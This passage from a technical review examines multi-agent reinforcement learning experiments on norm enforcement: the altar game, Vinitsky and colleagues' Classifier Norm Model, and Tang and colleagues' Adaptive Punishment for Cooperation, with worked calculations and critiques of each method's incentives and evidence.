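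| Enforcer's net reward for hitting a red agent | 0 | −10 | −10 |

The enforcer's gain of 10 is a bounty of 20 minus a punishment cost of 10. If a share $q$ of an enforcer's hits land on offenders, the average hit earns it

$$10q - 10(1-q) = 20q - 10$$

points, which is positive when $q$ is above 50%. The threshold in the earlier berry game was 57%.

This threshold is easy to pass at the start of training. If untrained agents plant the three colours equally often, two thirds of the coloured agents are offenders, and so is every grey one. An enforcer that zaps whoever is nearest then earns at least 3.3 points per hit on average. Agents can therefore learn that zapping others is worthwhile before they learn anything about colour. They need to tell colours apart only once about half the group is red. Zaps that hit nobody carry no penalty, and the agents fired many of them.

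The bounty for correct zaps is also large compared with the reward for eating. Based on the Melting Pot figures, an agent that eats all three colours equally in an evenly mixed field earns about 41 points from berries in an episode, while five correct zaps earn it 50.

### Results

All 16 agents learned independently, using PPO in episodes of 2,000 steps. Under free sanctioning, they never settled on a colour, but in both rule conditions, more than 95% of the berries were the same colour halfway through an episode.

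The appendix to *Altared Environments* shows the field after 50, 100, 200 and 400 rounds of training, and the altar group was closer to a monoculture than the hidden-rule group each time. By round 400, most agents in the altar group had stopped planting other colours or eating without planting, while several in the hidden-rule group still did one or the other.

The altar group also had the highest collective return, and it stayed ahead of the hidden-rule group throughout training. This return counts berries and fines but not bounties or punishment costs, so each punishment lowers it by 10 points whether or not the target was an offender. Leaving out bounties is sensible, because the environment pays them and they would offset the fines. It also makes the altar group's lead more impressive, since this group punished correctly more often, and each punishment lowered its score. But leaving out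 punishment costs omits half of the 20 points that the group loses from a misdirected punishment.

Misdirected punishment declined in both rule conditions. Correct punishment kept rising in the altar group, while the hidden-rule group gradually stopped punishing. Trivedi and colleagues consider this the more interesting result. They argue that agents may forget to plant once the field is red, and that the altar group had learned to keep policing them.

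Correct punishments may have risen because there were more offenses to punish, even if enforcers punished the same share of offenders as before. In the earlier berry game, correct punishments peaked and then declined as agents learned to obey, which left fewer offenders. In the altar group, they kept rising even though most agents had come to comply. This may be because a field that ripens faster provides more meals, and each meal can turn the eater grey and make it worth 10 points to any enforcer nearby. Measuring the share of offenders punished would test this explanation, but the paper reports the number of punishments.

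These fines may also achieve very little late in training. A berry appears to keep its colour after an agent eats it, so an all-red field would stay red without further planting. Even a field that is 95% red produces about 90% of what a full monoculture would. At that stage, fining an agent that has eaten without planting mostly enforces a duty that no longer helps anyone, much like a silly rule.

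### How much the comparison supports

Trivedi and colleagues do not report how many times they trained each group, and they give no error bars or statistical tests in the text or appendix. Populations in the 2022 berry game differed noticeably from one another under identical rules, so the altar group's lead could be partly due to chance.

Training was also short. Each round used 32,000 steps of experience, so 400 rounds come to at most 12.8 million steps per agent, compared with about a billion in the 2022 game. The hidden-rule group might have caught up with more training. The main claim for the altar, that it helps agents learn faster and with smaller losses, could still hold in that case, but the altar would not be necessary for learning the rule.

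The failure under free sanctioning is hard to interpret because this condition lacks both the rule and the payments for enforcing it. Without the payments, agents gained nothing immediate from punishing anyone, whatever colour they wanted the field to be. The missing rule cannot fully explain the failure, since agents trained by Köster, McKee and colleagues formed conventions without one, though their game differed in several ways, including a beam that temporarily removed its target.

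A fourth condition with a visible altar but no bounty would have helped. Unlike the buyers in Hadfield and Weingast's model, an enforcer in the altar game collects its 10 points whether or not anyone else punishes the same offender, so it doesn't need to coordinate. The experiment can show whether a sign helps agents learn which zaps earn a reward, but it does not test whether a sign can coordinate enforcers who would achieve nothing alone.

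### Whether the agents read the altar

Because the altar always showed red in the reported experiments, an agent could earn every available bounty by learning to zap anyone who was not red, without ever visiting the altar. The same habit works equally well under the hidden rule, and an agent that has learned it gains no information from the altar.

Trivedi and colleagues suggest that the altar helps agents connect the rule with the reward for enforcing it. This is possible, but agents have little reason to make that connection when the sign never changes. The memory slot is only ever empty or red, so it shows whether an agent has visited the centre of the map but not what the rule is. The altar could also have helped by drawing agents to the centre, where enforcers could find them more easily, or by adding an input that changed how the networks learned.

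A simple test would be to switch the altar to green after training and see whom the agents zap. Agents that had learned to read the altar would start zapping red agents instead of green ones, while those that had only memorised the rule would keep zapping green agents and lose 10 points each time. Another useful control would be an altar with a meaningless pattern. If it helped the agents as much as the red altar did, the benefit could not come from the rule on display.

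Choosing red as the approved colour also made the task easier, because half the agents preferred red. None preferred blue, so a rule approving blue would have required every agent to plant a colour other than its favourite.

Hadfield, Hadfield-Menell and Trivedi later set out a stricter standard in a 2026 research agenda for the Knight First Amendment Institute. They consider an agent competent with norms if it does nearly as well as one that already knows the rules, across a range of groups with different rules. The altar experiment has only one rule, so an agent could meet this standard there by memorising it. They also point out that an agent that can learn a rule only by breaking it and being punished can never quite match one that knows the rule from the start.

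Suppose the altar game is extended so that the approved colour changes at random between episodes and enforcers fine every agent that plants the wrong one. An agent that cannot see the rule has to try colours until it finds the right one. It would guess wrong once per episode on average and lose 10 points. Reading the altar would avoid this loss, but the agent would have to spend time walking there.

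### An altar that changes colour

In a later version of the experiment, the rule changes over time. Hadfield and Trivedi presented this version with three other researchers in a December 2024 conference tutorial, *Cross Disciplinary Insights Into Alignment in Humans and Machines*. It uses the Commons Harvest orchard, with seven agents and six patches of apples. The patches form a red, a blue and a green zone, and the rule allows harvesting in only one zone at a time. The environment picks this zone at random, favouring zones with more apples, and picks again when the apples there fall below a threshold. The altar changes colour to match. If all the zones are badly depleted, it shows a yellow fire, meaning nobody should harvest.

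A punished agent leaves the game for 25 steps. The enforcer loses 10 points for each punishment and gains 20 if its target was harvesting in the wrong zone. The enforcer's net rewards are therefore the same as before, but memorising one colour no longer works. If harvesters spread evenly across the zones, an enforcer that ignores the altar and zaps any of them earns 3.3 points per hit on average, while one that knows the current rule can earn 10.

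Groups with the altar had a significantly higher collective return than groups under the same changing rule without one. They also depleted significantly less of the orchard, punished significantly more offenders and made fewer misdirected punishments. Their agents learned to visit the altar consistently, even though each visit took time away from the apples. This is much better evidence that agents used what the altar showed. However, the slides don't describe the statistical tests, and it is unclear whether the collective return includes bounties and punishment costs. If it does, part of the higher return could come from bounties rather than apples.

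The agents still relied on the environment to track the apples, determine when each zone needed a rest and reward them for enforcing it. The altar was also always right. Without that guarantee, agents would have to find out whether anyone enforces a posted rule. *Normative Modules* (2024) gives language-model agents a version of this problem, in which several chieftains announce which fruit to harvest but the group follows only one of them.

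The tutorial left open whether agents can learn to "punish what's on the altar" as a general habit. The proposed test is to train agents with an altar in one of two games, the orchard or the poisonous berries, then move them to the other to see whether they learn the new rule faster or more reliably. Hadfield's (2026) curriculum vitae, dated June, still lists the altar project as work in progress.

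Language models can already read a rule, so researchers can measure the value of stating one without first teaching agents to look for it. In *NormGym*, a newcomer has to complete two errands without breaking an arbitrary local rule. GPT-5.6 Sol succeeded in 90.7% of test episodes when given the rule in advance, but in only 44.0% when it had to infer the rule from how the group behaved and whom the group punished. The newcomer can only move or wait, so the result covers compliance but not enforcement.

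## Agents that learn the rule from whom the group punishes

The poisonous-berry game and the altar game both have a built-in rule and reward agents for enforcing it. Vinitsky and colleagues' Classifier Norm Model, published as a preprint in 2021 and in a journal in 2023, lets the group find its own rule instead. Each agent learns from a public record which behaviour the group tends to punish, and it receives a small pseudo-reward for punishing the same behaviour. Groups of these agents collected more reward than ordinary independent learners and agreed more closely on what work to do. But the method doesn't check whether a rule is good, and some groups settled on one that suited none of their members.

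### A public record of punishments

Vinitsky and colleagues call their setting a Markov game with public sanctions. It is a partially observed Markov game in which all agents also know in advance which events count as punishment and, after every step, receive the same record of who punished whom and who held back from punishing.

An agent has an opportunity to punish when another agent is within range of its zapping beam. Each opportunity adds an entry

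$$(i,\; j,\; c,\; z)$$

to the record. Here $i$ is the agent with the beam, $j$ is its potential target, and $c$ is the context, meaning what $i$ could see just before it acted. The last item, $z$, is 1 if $i$ zapped $j$ and 0 if it did anything else. A zap counts as disapproval of the target's recent behaviour, and holding fire counts as approval.

In general, the context could include everything the agent has seen and done, but a single image is enough in these games because agents change colour according to what they have recently done. Vinitsky and colleagues compare this to an adult who can scold a child with chocolate all over its face without having seen it steal the cookie.

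The car horn is an everyday example of public punishment. Each honk is recorded as disapproval, and each time a driver could have honked at a nearby car but didn't is recorded as approval. Dashboard cameras and microphones could feed these records into a database. *A Review of Cooperation in Multi-agent Learning* (2023) gives a more human version, in which everyone gossips about each zap and each missed chance to zap.

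Agents that use the record don't have to reveal their rewards, as the envious and guilty agents of Hughes and colleagues did. Vinitsky and colleagues consider this an advantage for privacy. However, each entry contains an image of what one agent saw, so the agents still share a good deal.

### From the record to a rule

Each agent trains its own classifier, a neural network separate from its policy, to predict whether a context will lead to a zap. The training data come in stretches of 100 steps, which can contain up to 1,600 opportunities in a group of 16. If agents hold their fire in most of these, a classifier could be right nearly every time by always predicting no punishment. Training therefore draws 32 zaps and 1,024 non-zaps at random and gives the two sets equal weight. If $f(c)$ is the predicted probability of a zap, the classifier minimises the cross-entropy loss

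$$\mathcal{L} = -\lambda\left[\frac{1}{32}\sum_{z=1}\log f(c) \;+\; \frac{1}{1024}\sum_{z=0}\log\bigl(1-f(c)\bigr)\right],$$

where $\lambda$ sets how fast it learns. The loss is low when $f(c)$ is near 1 for the zaps and near 0 for the rest.

The equal weighting has a consequence that matters for everything that follows. The best possible prediction is

$$f^*(c) = \frac{P(c \mid z=1)}{P(c \mid z=1) + P(c \mid z=0)},$$

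which is above one half exactly when agents zap in context $c$ more often than they zap on average. A context can therefore count as disapproved even if agents hardly ever punish in it, as long as they punish even less elsewhere.

Suppose that early in training, agents have 1,000 opportunities to zap a grey agent and 1,000 to zap a red one. They zap more or less at random, hitting grey agents 30 times and red agents 20 times. Grey agents make up 60% of the zaps and about 50% of the non-zaps, so the classifier's best prediction for grey is $0.60/(0.60+0.50)$, or about 55%. For red it is 44%. The classifier therefore puts the two colours on opposite sides of 50%, even though agents left both alone at least 97% of the time.

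### A motive to punish with the group

A prediction alone gives an agent no reason to punish anyone. The second part of the method adds a pseudo-reward for each zap that hits another agent:

$$u_i = r_i + \begin{cases} +\alpha & \text{if } i \text{ zaps and its classifier predicts disapproval,} \\ -\beta & \text{if } i \text{ zaps and its classifier predicts approval,} \\ 0 & \text{if } i \text{ does not zap.} \end{cases}$$

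Here $r_i$ is the reward from the game. The penalty $\beta$ is twice the reward $\alpha$ in the main experiments, so a zap is worthwhile on average only if more than two thirds of an agent's hits agree with its classifier. The agent's policy network also receives the classifier's prediction, so the agent doesn't have to guess it.

In Allelopathic Harvest, $\alpha$ is 0.2 and $\beta$ is 0.4. If a prediction above one half counts as disapproval, the 50 zaps in the example would earn $30 \times 0.2 - 20 \times 0.4 = -2$ points of pseudo-reward. The 30 zaps at grey agents alone would earn 6. Training therefore pushes agents to spare red agents, so the next record shows a larger difference between the colours, and the classifier's predictions become more certain. Vinitsky and colleagues call this a bandwagon effect, and it can turn a chance difference of ten zaps into a rule.

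The pseudo-reward resembles the bounty in the earlier poisonous-berry game, but it is generated inside the agent and depends on what the group has been punishing rather than on a fixed rule of the environment. It is also much smaller in Allelopathic Harvest, where it is 0.2 points, a fifth of the value of an ordinary berry. A correct punishment in the poisonous-berry game brought a net reward worth nearly four berries. In the second game, Clean Up, $\alpha$ is 1 point, the same as an apple, and $\beta$ is 2.

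### Two tasks and a two-stage zap

Vinitsky and colleagues used a version of Allelopathic Harvest with the same 16 agents and three colours as the altar game. In this version, an agent turns grey after eating with probability $1-m$, where $m$ is the share of berries in the most common colour. An eater turns grey two times in three in an even mix, but only one time in ten in a field that is 90% red. The designers added this feature because agents in a nearly uniform field had learned to keep recolouring berries just to avoid looking like free-riders.

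The other game, Clean Up with Startup Problem, adds a second kind of pollution to the familiar cleaning task. Apples grow faster when the remaining pollution is mostly of one kind, and they do not grow at all if agents clean both kinds equally. The group therefore has to agree on which kind to clean, and enough agents have to stop gathering apples to clean it.

The growth formula printed in the appendix gives almost the same rate for every mixture, which contradicts this description. A plausible correction, where $q$ is the share of one kind in the remaining pollution, is

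$$p = 0.05\left(1 - \bigl[4q(1-q)\bigr]^{10}\right).$$

Under this version, an even split produces no apples, a split of 60 to 40 gives about a third of maximum growth, and 70 to 30 gives more than four fifths. To do well, a group would then need only a moderate majority for one kind.

Cleaning turns an agent the colour of the pollution it removed. If it then eats more than 20 apples without cleaning again, it turns grey. As in Allelopathic Harvest, grey agents are typically free-riding.

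Punishment has two stages in both games. The first zap freezes the target for 25 steps and marks it. The mark fades after 50 steps if nobody zaps the target again. A second zap before the mark fades removes the target for another 25 steps and takes 10 points from it. The enforcer loses no points at either stage.

This makes punishment much heavier when agents agree on whom to punish. Suppose two agents pass the same target in turn, and each has a 30% chance of zapping an offender and a 10% chance of zapping anyone else. An offender is three times as likely as anyone else to be zapped by a given agent, but nine times as likely to be zapped by both (9% against 1%). An innocent agent hit by a stray shot usually loses only some time.

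This setting is easier for enforcers than Foraging because it deducts no reward for punishing. Enforcers still lose foraging time when they zap a rival, but they can also benefit, because a frozen rival eats nothing. The experiments therefore do not show that a pseudo-reward of 0.2 would sustain punishment that only hurts the enforcer.

### Results

Vinitsky and colleagues trained 20 groups in Allelopathic Harvest and 10 in Clean Up, and compared these with groups that used the same policy-gradient algorithm without the classifier's influence. Collective return includes fines but not the pseudo-reward. The games themselves neither reward nor penalize agents for punishing others.

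| | Allelopathic Harvest | Clean Up |
|---|---|---|
| Number of runs | 20 | 10 |
| Collective return | Higher | Higher |
| Agreement within the group | Most common colour above 50% of berries on average | One kind of pollution came to dominate more |
| Total zaps per episode | No visible change | Increased |

A colour share of just over 50% is far from a monoculture. Berries ripen in proportion to how many others share their colour, so a field with 50% of one colour and 25% of each of the others produces only 12.5% more than an even mix. A field that is 90% one colour produces about 2.4 times as much as the even mix. Runs varied widely, and those that came close to a monoculture probably account for much of the average gain.

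Most of the change in planting happened within the first 100 million steps. After that, groups that had reached a near-monoculture mostly stayed there, although one run fell back into complete free-riding. The plots show individual runs and the average but no error bars. Vinitsky and colleagues call the increase in Clean Up significant but don't report a statistical test in the text.

### The same zapping with different targets

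Vinitsky and colleagues conclude that their agents' collective return improved because the agents changed how they used the beam, not because they zapped less. Zapping less could also have raised the return, since the group would lose fewer points to penalties, but these agents zapped about as often as ordinary learners in one game and more often in the other.

The number of zaps is weaker evidence than it looks. Only a second zap carries a fine, so a group could zap just as often and still lose fewer points if it seldom hit the same agent twice. Knowing the number of fines as well would help.

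A better test asks which agents the group was zapping. The probability that an agent of a given colour suffers a zap is

$$P(\text{zap} \mid \text{colour}) = \frac{P(\text{colour} \mid \text{zap})\,P(\text{zap})}{P(\text{colour})}.$$

If grey agents make up 20% of the group but 40% of the targets, for example, they are twice as likely to be zapped as the average agent. Vinitsky and colleagues took the logarithm of each colour's probability of being zapped in Allelopathic Harvest and measured two differences. The difference between grey agents and agents of the dominant colour shows how strongly punishment discourages free-riding. The difference between agents of the second most common colour and agents of the dominant one shows how strongly it discourages working against the majority.

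The classifier and pseudo-reward strengthened the punishment of agents that departed from the majority's choice, so an agent could avoid zaps by planting the dominant colour. In the orchard game of Perolat and colleagues, being zapped did not teach agents restraint. This contrast supports the claim that zapping had come to enforce a rule in the planting game.

The rule may still have started with competition for food. Vinitsky and colleagues note that the classifier predicts zaps well from a single image, which suggests that the earliest pattern is something simple, such as zapping an agent that might take a visible berry. An agent that has just eaten is likely to be grey and near food, so selfish zaps would hit grey agents more often than others. The bandwagon effect could then turn this difference into a rule against free-riding, in which case the agents found a useful rule partly by chance.

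That would depend on luck in games with a forbidden resource. If agents mostly competed over ordinary berries, the record would show disapproval of agents near ordinary berries, and the method would amplify that instead. The method also requires offenders to look different from other agents, which they do not in Foraging.

A further control could give a group the same pseudo-reward for zaps that matched a scrambled classifier, unrelated to what the group had been punishing. This would show how much of the gain comes from agreement and how much from rewarding agents for zapping at all. The distinction matters especially in Clean Up, where zapping increased.

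### Three changes to the method

Vinitsky and colleagues stop training the classifier partway through, which freezes each agent's idea of what the group disapproves of. They tested this choice and two others in Clean Up, with ten runs for each variant:

| Change | Result |
|---|---|
| The classifier keeps learning | Large early rise in collective return, followed by a rapid decline |
| Each agent learns only from punishments it observes directly | Better than ordinary learners, but worse than with the public record |
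| $\alpha$ and $\beta$ both set to 0.9 | Slightly lower collective return, but still better than ordinary learners |

The second result means the public record is helpful but not essential. An agent that sees only nearby punishments has fewer examples for each update, so its classifier learns from noisier data. Agents that see different events may also learn different versions of the rule. The public record gives all agents the same examples, which helps their classifiers agree.

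In the third variant, an agent needs only half its hits, rather than two thirds, to match its classifier's predictions. A mismatched zap also loses it 0.9 points, slightly less than an apple is worth, so the agent gains by zapping an innocent rival if doing so wins it one extra apple. The small drop in return suggests that the method tolerates some zapping of this kind. But the test changes both the size of the penalty and its ratio to the reward, so it cannot separate their effects.

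Freezing the classifier matters most, and the designers chose the timing by hand. They ran the method without a freeze and looked for the point at which the classifier's balanced accuracy passed 90%. Balanced accuracy averages the success rates on zaps and non-zaps, so a classifier that never predicts a zap scores 50%. For Clean Up, they tried freezing at 50 million and 100 million steps and picked the earlier point. For Allelopathic Harvest, they tried only 100 million, although the main text mentions a freeze at 50 million. The freeze therefore came around the time when most of the learning in that game had finished. After it, agents could no longer revise their idea of the rule, so part of the later stability is built in.

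### Forgetting after successful deterrence

The decline without a freeze is a problem for any group that learns its rules from punishments, because once punishment deters violations, agents no longer see the examples that taught them what to punish. Vinitsky and colleagues suggest two possible causes of the decline but say they could not establish which was responsible.

The first risk is that agents learn to punish those who comply. Learning agents always take some random actions, so they zap a few cooperators by accident. Deliberate zaps outnumber these accidents while free-riders are common, but once free-riders are rare, most of the recorded zaps that the classifier learns from may be accidents.

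The equal weighting of zaps and non-zaps could make this worse. Suppose agents zap free-riders at half of all opportunities and cooperators at 1%. If 100 of 10,000 opportunities involve free-riders, there are 50 zaps at free-riders and 99 at cooperators, and the classifier's best prediction for a cooperator is 40%. If only 10 opportunities involve free-riders, the prediction rises to 49%, and a little noise in the 32 sampled zaps can push it above one half. From then on, agents earn pseudo-reward for punishing cooperators. This can happen without agents becoming more hostile, because the classifier's prediction depends on how often cooperators are zapped relative to the average, and that average falls as free-riding becomes rarer.

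The second possible cause is catastrophic forgetting, the tendency of a neural network to lose an old skill while it trains on new data. If the record contains no free-riders, updates that improve the classifier's predictions about cooperators can overwrite what it had learned about free-riders. Free-riding can then return unpunished.

If the first explanation is right, zaps at cooperators should increase before the collective return falls. If the second is right, free-riders should reappear and escape punishment. The group might then relearn the rule and repeat the cycle. Dasgupta and Musolesi saw small cycles of this kind in some of their populations. A breakdown of zaps by target during the decline could distinguish the two explanations, but the results for this variant show only the collective return averaged over ten runs. Averaging could also hide cycles that occur at different times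 in different runs.

Freezing the classifier prevents both problems in the classifier, but the policy network keeps training, so an agent could still stop chasing offenders. A frozen classifier also cannot adapt if the game changes and the old rule becomes harmful. Mixing stored examples of earlier offences into later training might preserve the rule while still allowing it to change.

Another option is to post the rule on a sign outside the agents' networks, like the altar in *Altared Environments*, which stays up even when there are no offenders to learn from.

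*A theory of appropriateness with applications to generative artificial intelligence* (2024) defines norms in terms of conventional patterns of sanctioning, much as Vinitsky and colleagues do, and conjectures that an established norm reinforces itself because every sanction steers people away from breaking it. The decline in Clean Up suggests a limit to this conjecture for agents that learn only from recent sanctions, because each successful punishment also makes it less likely that they will see another one to learn from.

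### Rules that nobody prefers

The bandwagon effect strengthens whatever pattern of punishment appears first. In Allelopathic Harvest, some groups settled on blue berries, which no agent prefers. If agents happen to plant a lot of blue early and punish those who do not plant, their classifiers learn to label blue agents as approved, and the group then punishes anyone who plants another color.

An all-blue field is still much better than no agreement. If agents eat whatever is ripe, the group earns about 2.25 times as many points in an all-blue field as in an even mix, and about 3.4 times as many in an all-red field. Switching from blue to red would double the reward of every agent that prefers red and leave the others as well off as before. But the first agents to plant red in a blue field would risk being zapped for it.

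Late in training, groups dominated by blue drifted slightly, which Vinitsky and colleagues think may be because no agent prefers the colour. The agents' preferences were too weak to undo the rule. The researchers also warn that their method might produce only harmful or deeply unfair rules in some games, and that the effort of maintaining even a harmless rule can outweigh its benefits. They regard the possibility of bad rules as a strength for modelling real societies, because people have many such rules too.

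The same problem arises in other models. In *The emergence of division of labor through decentralized social sanctioning* (Yaman, Leibo and colleagues, 2022), the group shares a table that specifies how much an agent in one role rewards or punishes an agent in another, and agents have to follow it. Yaman and colleagues point out that with the right table, a group can induce its members to choose any behaviour, useful or not. Boyd and Richerson reached the same conclusion about moralists.

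But their model includes a filter that the Classifier Norm Model lacks. It starts with a random table of rules, changes some entries, and lets agents learn under the new version. It keeps the change only if the group's score rises, where the score is the average payoff minus a small penalty for each rule in the table. This process produced rules under which agents paid others to take on necessary but poorly rewarded roles. A similar test could remove a blue rule, but someone would have to compare how whole groups perform under different rules. Agents that see only their own rewards and a record of punishments cannot make that comparison.

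A rule can also raise the group's collective return while treating members unequally, and the collective return would not reveal the inequality. *Unequal Norms Emerge Under Coordination Uncertainty in Multi-Agent Deep Reinforcement Learning* examines this in a task where agents with different skills produce and trade goods and must be predictable to earn a reward.

### What the method takes for granted

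The Classifier Norm Model avoids second-order free-riding by giving every agent a built-in motive to punish with the group. Vinitsky and colleagues justify this by citing research suggesting that people have a similar motive. In artificial agents, however, a designer has to build it in, and one who cared only about a single agent's score might leave it out and let the other agents do the policing. Every agent in the main experiments has the motive, so they do not show how many such free-riders a group could withstand.

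The motive also creates a perverse incentive. Because an agent earns pseudo-reward for zapping an offender but nothing for correctly leaving someone alone, it benefits from a steady supply of offenders, as enforcers did under the bounty in the poisonous-berry game. In Clean Up, where a correct zap is worth as much as an apple, this could draw agents away from both cleaning and eating.

The other large assumption is that everyone knows what a punishment means. In the record, every zap counts as disapproval, even one fired to get at a rival's apple, and not zapping always counts as approval, even if the agent was busy eating. Vinitsky and colleagues acknowledge the ambiguity in their car example, since drivers also honk to warn one another, but argue that the overall pattern of honking shapes driving regardless of what any one driver intended.

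That defence works if the motives behind stray punishments are unrelated to the rule. It is less convincing when agents can gain by disguising competition as policing. *Norm Enforcement for AI Agents* (2026), which studies language-model agents in competition, suggests that a system should account for whether the reported agent is a direct rival of the one reporting it. The Classifier Norm Model gives accusations against rivals and non-rivals the same weight.

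Finally, the classifier can learn only rules about things that are visible in one image. It might learn a rule such as "do not take the last apple", because an image can show a nearly bare patch, but it could not learn a rule against eating three berries in a row unless the game changed an agent's colour after the third. Vinitsky and colleagues suggest giving the classifier short video clips instead.

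### Later tests of the method

Later papers have mostly described the method rather than repeated its experiments. One person's reimplementation with PPO, *Meltingpot initial trials*, is marked as work in progress and reaches no conclusions.

Evidence from language models suggests that making punishments public does not by itself lead agents to learn from them. The newcomers in *NormGym* can see every punishment in their community, but they improve their understanding of the rule mainly after being punished themselves. The Classifier Norm Model avoids this weakness by training directly on everyone's punishments.

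Tang and colleagues report that in the two-player Coin Game, both agents using what they call the Classifier Norm Model came to punish every action and stopped collecting coins. This could happen if agents pursued the pseudo-reward at the expense of the game. However, Tang and colleagues credit the model to Yaman and colleagues, whose model has a compulsory table of punishments and no classifier. They also do not describe their implementation, so it is uncertain whether they tested the method that Vinitsky and colleagues designed.

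## Agents that detect harmful harvesting and adjust their fines

The Classifier Norm Model of Vinitsky and colleagues amplifies a group's existing pattern of punishment, whether or not the punished actions do any harm. Adaptive Punishment for Cooperation (APC), which Tang and colleagues published in May 2026, instead bases punishment on harm. Each agent learns which actions of others reduce its own reward and fines those actions automatically. In Foraging, special agents in APC groups stopped taking the forbidden berries, and none of the seven comparison methods came close to this result. However, APC agents never choose whether to punish, so the result provides little evidence about whether self-interested agents would choose to police others.

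### Predicting which actions do harm

Each agent $i$ has a network called the defection predictor. It takes in what $i$ sees and what all the agents other than some agent $j$ are doing, and it gives a probability $\sigma^{ij}(a)$ to each action $a$ that $j$ could take. Training maximises

$$J = \mathbb{E}_{a^j \sim \sigma^{ij}}\left[-r^i + \beta H(\sigma^{ij})\right],$$

where $r^i$ is agent $i$'s reward from the game. The entropy $H$ measures how evenly the probabilities are spread, and $\beta$ sets how much this counts. In effect, the predictor plays the part of $j$ and tries to make $i$'s reward as low as possible, so the most harmful actions get the highest probabilities. The entropy term stops it from putting everything on a single action.

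If $r^i(a)$ is what agent $i$ earns when $j$ takes action $a$ in a given situation, the best solution is

$$\sigma^{ij}(a) = \frac{e^{-r^i(a)/\beta}}{\sum_{a'} e^{-r^i(a')/\beta}}.$$

Suppose $j$ has five possible actions, one of which makes $i$ lose 2 points while the others don't affect $i$. With $\beta = 1$, the harmful action gets a probability of about 65% and each of the others about 9%.

An action counts as an offence if its probability is above $1/|\mathcal{A}^j|$, where $|\mathcal{A}^j|$ is the number of actions available to $j$. With five actions the threshold is 20%, the probability each would have if the predictor's output were the same for all five. The designers don't have to specify a rule, but the test is purely relative. If the harmful action took only 0.02 points from $i$, its probability would be 20.3%, which still makes it an offence. Even when nothing $j$ does affects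 $i$, small errors in the network will push some actions above the threshold.

Harm to oneself is also an imprecise sign that another agent has done something forbidden. An agent that reaches an ordinary berry first reduces its rival's reward without breaking any rule. The formula also counts only the reward at the current step, whereas a forbidden harvest in Foraging mostly damages berries that agents eat later. Tang and colleagues do not explain how the predictor detects this delayed harm, and they show its predictions only for two simpler games.

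The predictor is trained first and then frozen while the agents learn to forage. Offenders therefore face a fully trained predictor from the start of policy training, whereas ordinary learners must first learn to enforce reliably.

### From a prediction to a fine

The fine depends on how harmful the action is compared with the worst thing $j$ could have done. Agent $i$ sets a weight

$$w^{ij} = \begin{cases} \dfrac{\sigma^{ij}(a^j)}{\max_a \sigma^{ij}(a)} & \text{if } \sigma^{ij}(a^j) > \dfrac{1}{|\mathcal{A}^j|}, \\ 0 & \text{otherwise,} \end{cases}$$

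and applies it with probability $p^{ij}$. When it does, the offender loses $w^{ij}\delta$ and the enforcer loses $w^{ij}c$, where $\delta$ is the full fine and $c$ the full punishment cost. The worst available action always has a weight of 1, however little harm it does.

The punishment probability falls when punishing has not worked. Agent $i$ divides time into windows of equal length and records $f_s$, the frequency of $j$'s offences in window $s$. A window counts as a failure if offences are at least as frequent as in the window before, or within a small tolerance $\varepsilon$ of their average over all earlier windows. It does not count as a failure if offences are already rarer than $\varepsilon$. In window $m$, the probability is

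$$p^{ij} = 1 - \frac{\text{number of failures in windows } 1 \text{ to } m-1}{m-1}.$$

A modified public goods game shows how the parts fit together. Five agents each have 1 point and can put all of it, 0.2, 0.1 or nothing into a pool, which the game triples and divides equally. After training, the weights for these four choices were 0, 0.70, 0.79 and 1. Probabilities of 4%, 27%, 30.5% and 38.5% would produce them, given a threshold of 25%. Suppose that the full fine and punishment cost are both 0.7, as in the ordinary version of the game, and that an agent contributes 0.1:

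1. Its action has a probability of 30.5%, which is above the threshold. The weight is $0.305/0.385 \approx 0.79$, so a punishment takes 0.55 points from the offender and 0.55 from the enforcer.
2. In windows 0 to 3, the agent offended at 60%, 50%, 52% and 30% of its opportunities. With a tolerance of 5 percentage points, only window 2 is a failure, so in window 4 the probability is $1 - 1/3 \approx 0.67$.
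3. The expected fine from one enforcer is $0.67 \times 0.55 \approx 0.37$ points. By contributing 0.1 instead of 1, the agent keeps 0.9 points and loses 0.54 from its share of the pool, a gain of 0.36.
4. If all four others have the same weight and probability, the expected fines come to about 1.47 points. Contributing in full is then better by about 1.1 points, and the offender's next policy update makes it more likely.

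The probability rule saves points on offenders that never change, but it eventually leaves them almost unpunished. Tang and colleagues count the first two windows as successes by default, so an agent that offends all the time faces a punishment probability of $1/(m-1)$ in window $m$, which falls to 10% by window 11.

The rule can also count fines as failing when they are limiting offences. Suppose fines hold an agent's offences steady at 20%, when it would otherwise offend all the time. The offence rate in each window is close to the earlier average, so the window counts as a failure and the probability of a fine falls. If the agent then offends more, the following windows also count as failures, and fines become even less likely when they are needed.

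### Punishment that the agents do not choose

Each agent trains its policy on the reward

$$r^{i,\text{tot}} = r^i - \sum_{j \neq i} w^{ij}c - \sum_{j \neq i} w^{ji}\delta,$$

which subtracts the punishment costs it has paid and the fines it has received. But the policy only decides how the agent moves and forages. The formulas above decide whom it punishes, so an agent that loses reward by punishing cannot learn to stop. The most it can do in the grid games is keep offenders out of sight, because agents can fine only those within view.

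Yaman and colleagues also make punishment compulsory. They justify this by assuming a metanorm that makes everyone punish as the group requires. Tang and colleagues criticise earlier methods for relying on special assumptions about the environment, but their own method builds a comparable assumption into the agent.

Their proof for the ordinary public goods game shows how much depends on it. Let $e$ be the contribution, $R$ the number by which the game multiplies the pool, and $n$ the size of the group. If all the others fine every agent that contributes nothing, training changes an agent's probability of contributing in proportion to

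$$\frac{eR}{n} - e + (n-1)\delta.$$

The first two terms are what a contributor gets back minus what it puts in, and the last is the total fine it avoids. With $n = 5$, $e = 1$ and $R = 3$, the sum is $-0.4 + 4\delta$, which is positive when the fine $\delta$ is above 0.1. The agents then learn to contribute regardless of what the others do.

This holds only if everyone detects every offence and punishes it at full strength. The proof leaves out the adaptive probability. If the others punish with average probability $p$, the condition becomes $p\delta > 0.1$. A fine of 0.7 is then enough if $p$ is above about 14%, but a fine of 0.2 requires $p$ above 50%.

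The punishment cost drops out of the formula because an agent incurs it whether or not it contributes, but it did affect cooperation in the experiments. Groups cooperated fully with fines of at least 0.3 at every punishment cost up to 1.4, but with a fine of 0.2 they did so only when the cost was 0.4 or less. Tang and colleagues consider this highly consistent with the proof and suggest that high costs hinder learning when the fine is small. The adaptive probability may add to the problem, because when learning is slow, offences take longer to decline, more windows count as failures, and $p$ can fall too low to deter anyone.

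The same calculation shows what would happen if agents could choose to punish. Let $q$ be an agent's probability of punishing each offence and $x$ the probability that each of the others contributes. Punishing then reduces its expected reward by $qc(n-1)(1-x)$ per round, so training pushes $q$ down in proportion to

$$c(n-1)(1-x).$$

This is 1.4 points when the punishment cost is 0.7 and half the others contribute. The pressure disappears only when nobody offends. The agents in the proof learn to cooperate because training can change how they contribute but not how they punish.

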